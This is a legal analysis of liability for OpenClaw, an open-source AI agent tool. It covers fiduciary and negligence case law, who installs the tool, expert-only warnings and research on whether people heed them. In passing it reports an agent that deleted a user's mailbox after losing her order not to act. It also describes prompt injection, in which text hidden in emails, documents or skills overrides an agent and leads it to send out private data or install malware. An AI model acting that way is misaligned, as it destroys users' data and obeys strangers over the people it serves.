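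The Court of Appeal reversed her decision the next year. In *Tulip v Van der Laan and ors*, Lord Justice Birss (2023) considered it arguable that the developers were fiduciaries, meaning people who owe someone else a duty of loyalty, as a trustee does. Only the developers held the passwords needed to change the official code, so an owner who found a bug and wrote a fix could not apply it unless they agreed. In that sense, owners had arguably entrusted their property to the developers, who might then have a duty to fix reported bugs and perhaps even to rescue stolen coins. Birss also let the negligence claim proceed because it was closely related to the fiduciary claim. He did not discuss the licence, and he stressed that the court was deciding only that the case deserved a trial.

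The case never went to trial because Tulip gave notice on 16 April 2024 that it was dropping the claim (Law360, *Craig Wright’s Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim*, 2024). It therefore remains arguable that open-source developers owe such duties, but the case produced no ruling that they do.

That argument is weaker for OpenClaw in one respect, because an OpenClaw user can change their own copy without asking anyone, whereas bitcoin owners depend on a shared network. In practice, only users who can program have this freedom. A user who cannot read the code depends on the maintainers much as the bitcoin owners depended on the developers, and the maintainers use an expert-only disclaimer to try to avoid having such users. OpenClaw's maintainers are in a worse position on causation than the bitcoin developers, who were blamed for failing to undo a theft, because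 the maintainers' own software carries out the deletion when an agent deletes a mailbox.

The American case is more favourable to developers. Uniswap Labs created a platform on which people trade cryptocurrency tokens through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out trades automatically. Investors who had lost money on fraudulent tokens sued the company, its chief executive and its financial backers. Judge Failla dismissed the suit in August 2023 in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc*, calling it a "case of first impression", one that no earlier decision had settled. The Second Circuit largely agreed in *Nessa Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025). The judges said it "defies logic" to hold the drafter of a smart contract liable under federal securities law for someone else's misuse of the platform, and compared such claims to suing the New York Stock Exchange over a fraudulent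 share sale.

The appeal court sent the state-law claims back to Failla, who rejected those too on 2 March 2026. National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026) explains that the investors could not show that Uniswap knew of the particular frauds in time or gave them substantial help. The judge treated Uniswap like a bank, which is not liable merely because a money launderer has an account there. The dismissal was permanent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uniswap Labs Crypto Exchange Spared From ‘Scam Token’ Lawsuit* (2026).

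The phrase "defies logic" will not help makers of agent tools much, though they will certainly quote it. The Second Circuit decided *Risley* by summary order, which does not bind later courts, and the passage concerns securities law. More importantly, the investors lost money through other people's fraud, while the smart contracts worked as designed. The case would be a helpful comparison for OpenClaw's maintainers if a swindler had used the tool to send scam emails, but it has little bearing on Yue's complaint that the agent ignored her own instructions. The appeal judges also did not rely on an "as is" clause.

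The table shows how much the MIT clause itself would probably exclude if the user is a consumer who downloaded OpenClaw for free and, for the UK, if the maker was acting in the course of a business.

| Claim | United States | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: the software does not work properly | All of it, if any warranty arose without a sale | Nothing, but a giver is generally liable only for fraudulently concealed defects | Little to exclude, because quality rights generally require a price |
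| User: data or money lost through ordinary carelessness | Probably all of it, if the user accepted the licence | Nothing, but the gift rule probably defeats the claim | Only what is fair |
| User: data or money lost through gross negligence or recklessness | Nothing for recklessness; states differ on gross negligence | Nothing | Probably nothing, because the exclusion is unlikely to be fair |
| User: bodily injury | Nothing in product liability; states differ on negligence | Nothing, but the gift rule may require gross negligence | Nothing, if the injury was caused by negligence |
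| Third party: any loss | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, though the notice may be relevant to whether a duty of care existed |

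## Establish who uses the tool now and who brought it to them

Courts judge a maker by the users it should have expected, even if OpenClaw's maintainers say they made the tool for experts. Existing users are usually the best evidence of whom to expect. The date matters too, because a court generally asks what the maker knew or should have known when it supplied the version that did the harm. Hardly anyone could have predicted in November 2025 that retirees would queue for a weekend project, but by August 2026 the maintainers had nine months of evidence of who was using it.

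A claimant could use installation counts to show how far the tool has spread. User surveys, questions sent to the maintainers, marketing, one-click installers and paid setup services are better evidence of whether its users know what they are doing.

### Counting installations

Stars on GitHub do not measure users, and someone who pays a technician to set up OpenClaw may not even have an account there.

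Downloads are only a slightly better guide to how many people use the tool. Summify, a service that summarises talks by machine, gives a peak of 4.7 million a week for OpenClaw. Amplifying's *npm downloads* explains that figures from npm, a public library of software packages, count installs, not people, so one company's automated system can add thousands. Daily installs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million for a week in May 2026, then immediately fell back. Updates probably inflate OpenClaw's figure too. Its maintainers published 106 releases in 230 days, so one user who installed every release could account for more than 100 downloads.

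Internet scans are more informative. If strangers can reach an installation's control page from the internet, the installation is exposed, and security companies can find and count it. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* has an early count, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* has a later one by SecurityScorecard. The national figures in Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* also come from SecurityScorecard. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper proposing a way to classify AI agents, collects second-hand figures for the spring.

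| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Exposed installations | Censys |
| February | 40,214 | Exposed installations | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Mid-March | 85,000 in China, 48,900 in the US | Active installations | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Late March | About 500,000 | Exposed installations | *ASTELD* |
| April | Over 3 million | Monthly active users | *ASTELD* |

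The original sources for the late March and April figures most likely counted different things. *ASTELD* also gives 500,000 as the number of all running installations, which would mean that almost every one was exposed. Three million users would then come to six per installation, although the maintainers design the tool for one. But even a tenth of the published number of users would be 300,000 people, and a maker can't assume that so many strangers are all comfortable with "security hardening".

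Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, reported at the end of August that excitement about the tool had cooled substantially since its peak in March. No later count of users seems to be public.

According to Censys, OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. One user quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) claimed instead that the default settings opened the control page to anyone who found the address. Censys is the better source on this point, though a repackaged version could have had different settings. If Censys is right, someone had to change a setting to expose each of those 21,639 installations. Some of these people were probably experts in a hurry, so an exposed installation doesn't always indicate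 a lack of skill. Still, the count gave the maintainers public notice, around the time of Shadow's warning, that thousands of people were running the tool in a way the documentation advised against.

### Who the users are

The evidence most damaging to the maintainers comes from Steinberger. In an interview after the January renaming, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he recalled newcomers on the project's Discord server asking what a terminal was. He told them that anyone asking such questions shouldn't use the tool and might wait until the project had "figure[d] some stuff out". They installed it anyway. "So the cat's out of the bag," he concluded, and said security would be his next focus. Fridman added that he had seen many people on the server who knew nothing about programming.

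This helps the maintainers show that they gave a warning and meant it, but it also shows that by February their most senior member knew the warning was failing. A maker who knows that can no longer say it couldn't foresee beginners using the tool, though it may have other defences.

Surveys are less useful. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026) reports on 436 people who said they had used the tool. Of these, 42.2% were students, 21.1% were academics and researchers, and 36.7% were industry professionals, and 59.2% of the whole group had a postgraduate degree. The researchers recruited partly through online communities about AI and automation, which would tend to miss the retirees. The results suggest an educated user base, but people can have a postgraduate degree without knowing how to secure a server, and the survey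 doesn't show how many users would pass either of the project's own tests of expertise.

Contributing code usually suggests expertise, but AI has weakened that sign too. More than 18,000 people opened an issue (a bug report or request) or proposed a code change in eight months, according to a talk by Steinberger quoted in The AI Corner. Vincent Koc, a maintainer, told GitHub that a good proportion of the accepted changes from first-time contributors came from non-developers, who had used an agent to write them. The maintainers welcomed these people and helped them finish the work, so there is little doubt that they knew non-developers were using the tool.

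### The craze in China

On a Friday in March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside the headquarters of Tencent, the company behind the messaging service WeChat, to have OpenClaw installed on their laptops. Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, a reference to the project's lobster logo, reported that engineers from Tencent's cloud division helped students, retirees and office workers. China Innovation Watch described a retired aviation engineer waiting alongside a nine-year-old. Tencent planned installation centres in 17 cities, according to All About Industries' *Local AI Agents in China*. A Chinese technology writer mocked the housewives in the queue for not knowing what Node.js was (it is the software that OpenClaw runs on), which is evidence that an observer could see on the spot that the new users were not experts.

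People who didn't want to queue could pay about 500 yuan ($72) or more for a home visit. Some early adopters left full-time jobs to do this work. Gordon noted that installers also charged to remove the tool for customers who became too nervous to keep it.

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu all offered OpenClaw or a version of it through their cloud businesses. Local governments promised grants to firms that built on it. *ASTELD* attributes about 12% of web traffic to China and 16% to the United States, yet in mid-March China had nearly twice as many active installations as the United States. This may be because many Chinese users got the tool from a host or installer and never visited the project's own pages, where the maintainers' warnings are.

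Meanwhile, China's national internet emergency centre issued an alert about serious security risks, cited in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), and the industry ministry published a security advisory. Gordon cited a Bloomberg report that government agencies and state-owned enterprises had been warned against installing OpenClaw on work devices. These warnings put the maintainers on notice as well as the public, because a maker should keep up with what regulators publish about its product.

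Much of the craze was short-lived. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) found that within a month many non-technical people had discovered that setting up their own agent took too much time, skill and money. A lawyer for the maintainers could argue that the tool's difficulty was keeping non-experts out, which the disclaimer had failed to do. However, Tencent was by then offering QClaw, a one-click version that removed much of that difficulty.

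### What happens to the warning at a host

A host can keep the maintainers' warning, replace it or contradict it. AI.com, a business that advertised during the Super Bowl, promoted its planned OpenClaw service as easy to use "without any technical skills". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that visitors could only reserve a name in mid-February, so the promotion is evidence of the market AI.com wanted, not of actual users. Datawhale's *OpenClaw Quick Installation*, a Chinese guide, recommends AutoClaw to readers who want to skip the setup. They can download it, double-click, sign up and start without opening a terminal.

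Hosts may add their own safeguards, and AI.com promised tighter security. But *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* describes a security evaluation that found significant vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and all five related products tested, including QClaw and AutoClaw. A beginner who chose a packaged version because it looked safer could easily have been wrong.

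A host that sets up the tool automatically for each customer could use the "accept-risk" option to accept the maintainers' warning on the customer's behalf, or copy in a settings file that already records an acknowledgement. It is not publicly known whether any host does either. In its installation guide, NVIDIA instead tells users to read the security disclaimer and confirm if they agree to proceed. It is unclear from the press reports on the Tencent queue whether the engineer or the laptop's owner responded to the warning.

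A claimant's lawyer could settle the point by demanding the host's installation script. If the script contained the option, the recorded acknowledgement would be evidence only of what the host knew. The host could fix this by showing customers its own warning and recording their answers. How much liability shifts from the maker to the host depends on the rules for dividing responsibility, but the maintainers could foresee that scripts would use the option, since they wrote it for that purpose.

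### What the maintainers did as the audience grew

The maintainers took security more seriously as the project spread. Steinberger said in the Fridman interview that he had more or less hired a researcher who sent in a fix along with his complaint. In February, OpenClaw announced that Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of a security company, would be its lead security adviser. In the same announcement, it introduced automatic scanning of skills, the add-ons that extend what an agent can do. The scanner blocks skills it identifies as malicious, though the maintainers warned that it would miss a skill that used ordinary language to mislead an agent.

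When they tightened limits on which files the agent could reach, users complained, and Steinberger told GitHub that it was hard to find a default that was both convenient and safe enough. A court should take this difficulty into account. A volunteer project also has few people to work on it, and Osawa and Drew, in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, described volunteers struggling to keep up with demand.

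Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quoted his new aim of building an agent that "even my mum can use". In his own post, which Tsai (2026) reproduced, he called the move the fastest way "to bring this to everyone". Lawyers on both sides of a liability case would quote the line about his mother. He was describing a future product, and he added that it would need much broader changes and more thought about safety, so he evidently did not think OpenClaw was ready for her in February.

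Version 2.0, the August release also known as v2026.8.1, makes that reading harder to defend. In the announcement, OpenClaw's maintainers said they had started by simplifying installation. They cut much of the configuration, moved the rest out of the initial setup and rebuilt the browser app so that people could begin with a conversation. Their first example of a useful agent watches a parent's inbox for emails from the children's school. They also invited people to share the tool with their family. A maker who advertises to parents should expect them to use the tool, even though most have never secured a server.

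The release also has stronger safeguards, including better sandboxing, approval controls and per-user permissions. Franzen judged that these increasingly answered earlier worries about isolation, but "not necessarily by default". Beginners are the users least likely to find any safeguards that are switched off.

Simpler installation can also hide how much skill the tool still requires. In *Who is OpenClaw for?*, the developer uzyn complained that the earlier one-line installer guided users smoothly through the first steps but then left them to manage a permanently running server program, passwords and untrusted add-ons. Codecademy's *OpenClaw Tutorial* describes the tool as "accessible even for non-developers" but then lists comfort with the terminal as a prerequisite.

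### Products that outgrew their labels

Regulators have dealt before with products that their makers intended for a restricted group. The clearest case is lawn darts, which were heavy, metal-tipped darts that players threw at a ring on the grass. In 1970 the US government banned them as toys but allowed their sale as a game of skill for adults. The packaging had to carry a warning that they were not for children, and toy shops and toy departments could not stock them.

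Children got hold of lawn darts anyway. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that hospital emergency rooms treated about 6,100 lawn dart injuries from 1978 to 1986. Roughly four in five of the injured were 15 or younger. In 1987 a dart killed Michelle Snow, a seven-year-old in California. Her father had wanted only the volleyball equipment, but it came in a boxed set of games that included the darts.

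The Commission banned lawn darts altogether in December 1988. It concluded that the labels and sales conditions had not kept the darts away from children, and that no workable design standard would make them safe while leaving a dart that could stick in the ground. These measures failed even though they included a legal restriction on where shops could sell the darts. OpenClaw has no equivalent restriction, so anyone can download it.

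Small high-powered magnets are a closer parallel in one respect, because adults did want them. Companies sold sets of tiny magnetic balls as desk toys, with warnings to keep them away from children. If a child swallows two, they can attract each other through the walls of the gut and tear holes in it. The Commission issued its first rule against the sets in 2014, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2016 because the Commission had not properly justified its estimates of injuries and its view of the magnets' usefulness.

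*Magnet Injuries in Children* (Middelberg and colleagues, 2021) tracked what happened next through calls to American poison centres. Average yearly cases fell by a third while the sets were largely off the market. In 2018 and 2019, after the sets returned, cases were more than five times as high as in that period. A rise of that size is difficult to explain without the sets, although other things also changed over those years.

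In 2022 the Commission tried again. It estimated that emergency rooms had treated about 2,400 magnet ingestions a year from 2017 to 2021, and it knew of seven deaths since 2005, two of them abroad. The hospital figures include magnets from other products, because records often don't identify the source. The Commission reasoned that warnings were unlikely to work, since children often find magnets loose, long after the box is gone. Magnets in these products must now be too large to swallow or too weak to do this damage. The rule exempts products that sellers supply only to professionals, researchers, educators or industrial users for their work. An expert-only restriction can therefore still exempt a product, if the seller controls who gets it.

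"Research use only" labels also fail when the seller's own marketing contradicts them. Online shops have sold weight-loss drugs such as semaglutide in vials marked for research or "not for human consumption". In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration sent several of these sellers warning letters that treated the vials as unapproved drugs for people. American drug law lets the agency infer a product's intended use from how the seller promotes and distributes it, whatever the label says. The agency relied on the sellers' marketing and did not need a count of injuries, and no reliable count seems to exist.

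The comparison is unfair to Steinberger, who in January was sincerely trying to send beginners away. It better fits a host that keeps an expert-only notice in its terms while advertising to people without technical skills. None of the three histories determines the outcome of a private claim over an AI agent, and all three involve bodily harm, which most OpenClaw incidents do not. But they suggest that a label loses force once the product reaches people without it or the seller's conduct contradicts it.

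### The European rule on professional products

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, requires businesses to put only safe products on the consumer market. It covers any product that consumers are likely to use under reasonably foreseeable conditions, even if the maker did not intend it for them. According to its preamble, this includes products designed exclusively for professionals that later reached consumers. An expert-only label therefore doesn't take a product outside the Regulation. Authorities still consider warnings and the kinds of people likely to use the product when they decide whether it is safe.

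It is less clear whether the Regulation covers software. It defines a product as an "item" and, unlike the EU's new product liability rules, does not mention software in its definition. Its factors for assessing safety do include cybersecurity and a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". A small computer sold with OpenClaw installed is certainly an item, and an authority could consider how its software behaves. It is debatable whether OpenClaw downloaded on its own also counts as an item.

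The Regulation covers free supply, so giving OpenClaw away would not exempt it. But the supply must be part of a commercial activity, which is easier to show for a cloud company than for volunteers. The Regulation also addresses risks to consumers' health and safety, so an authority could use it to act against an agent that might tamper with a heating system or a medication reminder, but not to act over Yue's emails or Heyneman's 4,000 euros.

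## Test whether the maker may rely on the user's expertise

Some OpenClaw users are professionals, and American rules on the duty to warn can protect a maker when one of them is injured. Courts developed these rules in cases about slingshots, refrigerant, asbestos and prescription drugs. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general rules like these can deal with AI without new statutes. An American judge hearing a claim over an agent tool would start with them in any case. The rules don't depend on a contract, so they can help a maker even if the user never agreed to the licence. But they are a defence only to claims about warnings, and a claimant may also be able to challenge the tool's design.

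### Dangers the user should already know

A maker need not warn of a danger that people generally recognise. In *Bojorquez v. House of Toys*, a California case from 1976, a child bought a slingshot and injured someone's eye with it. The victim sued the retailer and the wholesaler for selling it without a warning, and lost because the danger of a slingshot is common knowledge. She had neither bought nor fired the slingshot, so the rule can defeat a third party's claim as well as a user's.

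Only some of an agent's dangers are obvious. Anyone who gives an agent control of a mailbox should realise that it might delete something. Far fewer people would guess that it might follow an instruction hidden in a stranger's email, or lose the user's own instruction when the conversation gets too long.

Under the sophisticated user defence, a maker also need not warn members of a trade about dangers that the trade generally knows. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008). William Keith Johnson repaired large air-conditioning systems. If pipes still contain the refrigerant R-22, the heat from brazing them (joining them with molten metal) can turn the refrigerant into phosgene, a poisonous gas. Johnson alleged that phosgene had scarred his lungs and sued American Standard, which had made one of the units, for not warning him.

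Johnson had taken a year-long course and passed a five-part exam for the highest federal certificate in his field. Manufacturers and technicians had generally known of the danger since at least 1931. From 1997, Johnson received a safety sheet every time he bought R-22, and he sometimes read it. Yet he said he had never heard of phosgene and had not understood that he should avoid heating the refrigerant.

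All seven judges of the California Supreme Court ruled for American Standard. They reasoned that people don't need to be warned of what they already know, and that a maker cannot find out which technicians have forgotten their training. The test is therefore what members of the trade should know, even if the individual did not know it. The court wrote that people who present themselves as trained "are saying to the world" that they have the knowledge of their group. The judges also worried that users would stop paying attention to warnings if makers had to warn about everything.

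In California the defence applies to both negligence and strict liability claims. Federal courts in Michigan and New Jersey had earlier limited it to negligence, reasoning that a strictly liable seller must warn every foreseeable user, including experts.

Mondaq's *The California Supreme Court Adopts the Sophisticated User Doctrine* distinguishes the California test, which concerns what the user should have known, from the older Restatement rule, which concerns what the maker had reason to believe, and suggests that a defendant could arguably rely on either. OpenClaw's maintainers would choose the California test, because under the Restatement rule a claimant could quote Steinberger's remark that the cat was out of the bag. But the judges in *Johnson* wrote that the duty to warn disappears when "the expected user population is generally aware of the risk", so evidence about retirees and students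 would still be relevant under the California test.

The maintainers could build a decent argument on *Johnson*. From early 2026, the setup notice told people who were not comfortable with basic security and access control not to run OpenClaw, so a person who carried on had arguably claimed to have that knowledge. If the claim was untrue, the maker should not be liable for the resulting harm. But Johnson's certificate was evidence of specific knowledge, because federal law required it for work on commercial equipment and the study guide covered the hazard that hurt him. A person can feel comfortable with access control without passing an exam, and can understand it well without knowing how a language model goes wrong.

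The defence would be strongest against someone like Summer Yue, the Meta alignment director whose agent deleted her emails. A maker's lawyer would say that specialists in AI behaviour know that agents disobey. A judge would have to consider the particular danger, that the software would drop a direct order when it compressed a long conversation. Many people who build agents knew in February 2026 that compression loses detail, but it is more debatable whether they generally expected it to lose an order not to act. The court in *Johnson* measured the trade's knowledge at the date of the injury, so the publicity about Yue's inbox probably strengthens the defence against an engineer who later makes the same mistake, but much less against a retiree who hasn't heard about it.

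### Leaving the warning to an expert buyer

Makers often supply a product to an expert who passes it on to people who know nothing about it. The California Supreme Court considered such a case in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). In the 1970s Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products. Traces of the crocidolite ended up in Johns-Manville's cement pipes. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled the dusty pipes between 1969 and 1979, and nobody warned him about them. In 2011 he learned he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer.

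A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville and 18% to Special Electric. The trial judge then gave judgment for Special Electric, which had argued that it had no duty to warn a buyer that already knew the dangers of asbestos. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have let the jury's verdict stand.

Under *Webb*, a supplier can leave the warning to its buyer if it proves two things. It must show that it warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was aware or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also show that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn downstream users. Whether that reliance was reasonable depends on how grave the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned users directly.

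Special Electric had never tried to show that it relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but there was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other types, and at least one of Special Electric's salespeople had told customers that crocidolite was safer. A maker of ski bindings avoided liability in a 1990 case that the California Supreme Court discussed with approval. The company had told a rental shop that its bindings did not work with certain untreated boots, and had explained how to recognise and treat those boots. It had no effective way to warn each skier, and the shop had its own legal duty to do so.

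A cloud company such as Tencent is about as expert a recipient as OpenClaw's maintainers could have. But the maintainers publish the code for anyone to download, which is poor evidence that they were relying on Tencent to warn its customers. They can also warn each user directly with an on-screen notice, which a broker of raw asbestos could not do.

A host could remove that notice, and the maintainers could hardly prevent it, because the MIT licence lets anyone change the code. But the court added that a supplier cannot ignore known facts suggesting that its warnings may not reach users. A host's public promise that its customers need no technical skills would be such a fact, at least once the maintainers had heard of it.

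Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result in *Webb* but saw no reason to let a supplier merely assume that its buyer knew of a danger, because putting a warning in a sales contract or on the packaging costs so little. She also thought that information technology might now enable even suppliers of raw materials to reach the people at risk. Her argument is more persuasive for software, which can display a warning on the user's screen.

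### Why drug makers can rely on doctors

The best-known rule of this kind is the learned intermediary doctrine. Under this doctrine, a manufacturer satisfies its duty to warn users by giving appropriate warnings to the specialised people who may prescribe or administer the product (*Amanda Watts v. Medicis Pharmaceutical Corporation*, Arizona Supreme Court, 2016). A drug company can therefore warn the doctor instead of the patient. The RISE Act, a bill in the US Congress, would apply a similar idea to AI that professionals use.

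Courts justify the rule mainly on the ground that a doctor, who knows the patient as well as the drug, can use the warning to decide whether that patient should take the risk. They have also been reluctant to interfere between doctors and patients, and have assumed that drug companies could not easily reach patients or explain complicated risks to them.

In the Ninth Circuit case *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), nobody made that individual decision. In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within thirty days he showed symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran the clinic, and posters urged everyone to "KO Polio". Each bottle of 100 doses came with a leaflet that mentioned the risk, but the pharmacist did not read it and Davis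 never saw it.

The government had put the risk from the vaccine at less than one case per million doses, mostly among adults. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that this risk was not unreasonable. The judges replied that the government had predicted only about 0.9 natural cases of polio per million people over 20 for 1962, the year before Davis took the vaccine. He therefore faced a similar risk with or without the vaccine, and he should have been able to make the choice himself. This reasoning matters for makers of agent tools, who will also be able to say that serious failures are rare. If a failure is bad enough that a sensible person might decline the risk, its rarity does not excuse the lack of a warning.

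Wyeth also argued that it had warned the medical society that bought the vaccine. The judges accepted that this would normally be enough for a prescription drug. But the clinic had given the vaccine "to all comers", without a doctor weighing the risks for each person. Wyeth therefore had to make sure that warnings reached the public, either directly or by obliging the medical society to give them. The court sent the case back for a new trial, at which Davis would still have to prove that the vaccine had caused his illness. Judge Hamlin dissented because the society knew of the risk and had taken charge of the programme.

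In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), summarised in LSU Law's *Court Rejects Nurses as Learned Intermediaries for Mass Immunizations*, another federal appeals court followed *Davis* even though a nurse at the county clinic had read the leaflet. The nurse had not passed on the warning.

The queue outside Tencent's headquarters resembled the clinic in West Yellowstone. Trained people gave a powerful product to everyone who turned up, and they are unlikely to have examined each person's accounts and habits first. But Wyeth's salesman had helped to organise the clinics, and the company knew that they gave no warnings. No evidence has emerged that OpenClaw's maintainers helped to organise the installation events, so *Davis* is a better precedent against the host than against the maintainers.

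### Advertising to patients

Drug companies later began to advertise to the public. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al* (1999), women sued over Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of the arm. The women said that Wyeth had advertised Norplant on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* from 1991, praising its convenience and mentioning no dangers. They complained of many side effects, including pain and scarring when doctors removed it.

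The judges decided by five to two that a company that markets a drug directly to patients can be liable to them if its advertising lacks an adequate warning. The majority reasoned that a company that spends heavily on reaching patients cannot claim that it has no way to talk to them. Courts would presume that a company had done enough if it complied with federal rules on drug warnings. The majority also cited research suggesting that consumers often took general warnings, such as advice to see a doctor, as reassurance that their condition was treatable. The two dissenters thought that the state's product liability statute had already settled the matter in the companies' favour.

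Most other courts have not followed New Jersey. In *Centocor, Inc. v. Patricia Hamilton and Thomas Hamilton* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court reversed a lower court that had created an advertising exception. Patricia Hamilton had no evidence that a better warning would have changed her doctors' decision to prescribe the drug. Texas Lawbook reports that she had decided to take it before she saw the company's video, and that the judges left room for exceptions in a future case. In *Watts*, Arizona's judges also refused to make an exception to the doctrine. AZ Big Media's *Jones Skelton Hochuli earn favorable opinion in AZ Supreme Court*, a piece about the winning lawyers, says the vast majority of states follow it.

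The patients' losses in these cases help makers of agent tools less than they seem to. In Texas and Arizona, a doctor still had to approve the drug, however persuasive the advertisement, but a parent who sees OpenClaw's announcement about watching the school's emails can install OpenClaw without asking anyone.

### What a command-line test measures

In all these rules, the expert either knows the particular danger or judges it for someone else. Shadow's test, whether a person can run a command line, doesn't establish either. It is like giving a sedative to everyone who can open a child-resistant cap. The cap usefully keeps toddlers out, but an adult who opens it may still not know that the pills are dangerous with alcohol.

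People can also pass the test without learning anything, by asking a chatbot for each command and pasting in the answers. They may then have no idea what they permitted.

The setup notice's advice to get help from someone experienced comes closer to the medical model. A friend who understands security could look at the user's accounts, advise against connecting the bank and give the agent access to only one calendar. But a friend has no professional duty to do this and usually doesn't supervise the agent after installing it. A company's IT department fits the model better because it knows what the employees do, can restrict the agent's permissions and remains responsible for the system. The reasoning in *Webb* could protect maintainers who gave such a department detailed warnings and had good reason to think it would act on them. It would be harder to apply that reasoning if they relied on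 a stranger who charges 500 yuan for a home visit.

### Terms of use in the case against OpenAI

The closest AI case concerns a chatbot and an age restriction. Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

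In its response that November, OpenAI attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Lawler reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* that the company cited terms prohibiting teenagers from using the service without a parent or guardian's consent. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was trying "to find fault in everyone else", including Adam, ThePrint reported. No court seems to have published a ruling on this defence yet, so the case shows only that a large AI company considers it worth arguing.

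"Unforeseeable" is the weakest word in OpenAI's list. OpenAI's rule that teenagers need consent suggests that it had considered teenage users, and it could have expected some of them to ignore the rule. After the family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT. California law generally bars evidence of later safety measures to prove negligence, but the state's courts have admitted such evidence in strict liability cases, so the family might be able to use the new controls to show that a safer product was feasible.

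An expert-only disclaimer is open to the same objection, because a maker would not need to tell beginners not to use its agent unless it expected some to try. It is also harder to enforce than an age limit, because a company can at least ask for proof of age, but no document shows that a person understands agents.

### Expert-only warnings from large companies

Microsoft published a warning of this kind in November 2025, when it began testing AI agents in Windows 11. On its support page, *Experimental Agentic Features*, it advised people to turn the features on only if they understood the security implications. It explained that malicious text in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and cause the agent to send out private data or install malware. The features were off by default, and only an administrator could turn them on.

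This warning is better than Shadow's in that it names a danger and its consequences, but it gives weaker support to the sophisticated user defence. Schools, shops and grandparents use Windows, so Microsoft could not plausibly argue that its expected users generally know about prompt injection. Once an administrator turned the features on, every account on the machine could use them. On a family computer, the person using the agent might not be the parent who read the warning.

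Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions" that turns off requests for approval. The warning in the name is hard to miss, and the person who types it is usually the person who will run the agent, but it includes no explanation of the danger.

### Whether people heed warnings

Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a seller who gives an adequate warning may assume that people will read and heed it. Research on software gives some reason to doubt that they do.

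Users are least likely to see a warning in the licence terms. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those looked at only a small part of it. The shoppers did not know that anyone was studying their reading habits, so the result is more reliable than a survey. A maker that puts its only warning in the licence should assume that almost nobody will see it.

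Warnings that interrupt people can be much more effective. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users. People clicked past only 7% of Firefox's malware warnings and 23% of Chrome's. When the warning was about a problem with a site's security certificate, they clicked past 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Differences in the warnings' design probably explain part of the gap between the browsers, although their users also differed.

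In the same study, Akhawe and Felt treated the use of Linux or of a test version of the browser as a rough sign of technical skill, and found that these groups clicked past some kinds of warning more often than other people did. Experts may have had good reasons, since they can sometimes tell a false alarm from a real one, but a maker still cannot assume that a skilled user will be careful.

Felt and colleagues later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to help people understand the danger, but *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) reports that they failed. The new design did make the safe choice more prominent, however, and nearly 30% more users took it. OpenClaw's setup program similarly makes "no" the default answer. That may improve safety by turning some beginners away, but it does not help a maker prove that the people who chose "yes" understood the risk.

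Agents present a further difficulty because they can ask for permission dozens of times in one task. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests were presumably harmless, such as running a test, and a perfectly attentive user would have approved those too. The 93% figure therefore does not measure how well approval protects people, which depends on the share of harmful requests that users refuse. Anthropic was worried that people stop paying close attention when they approve so many requests, and it built an automatic check to take over many of the decisions.

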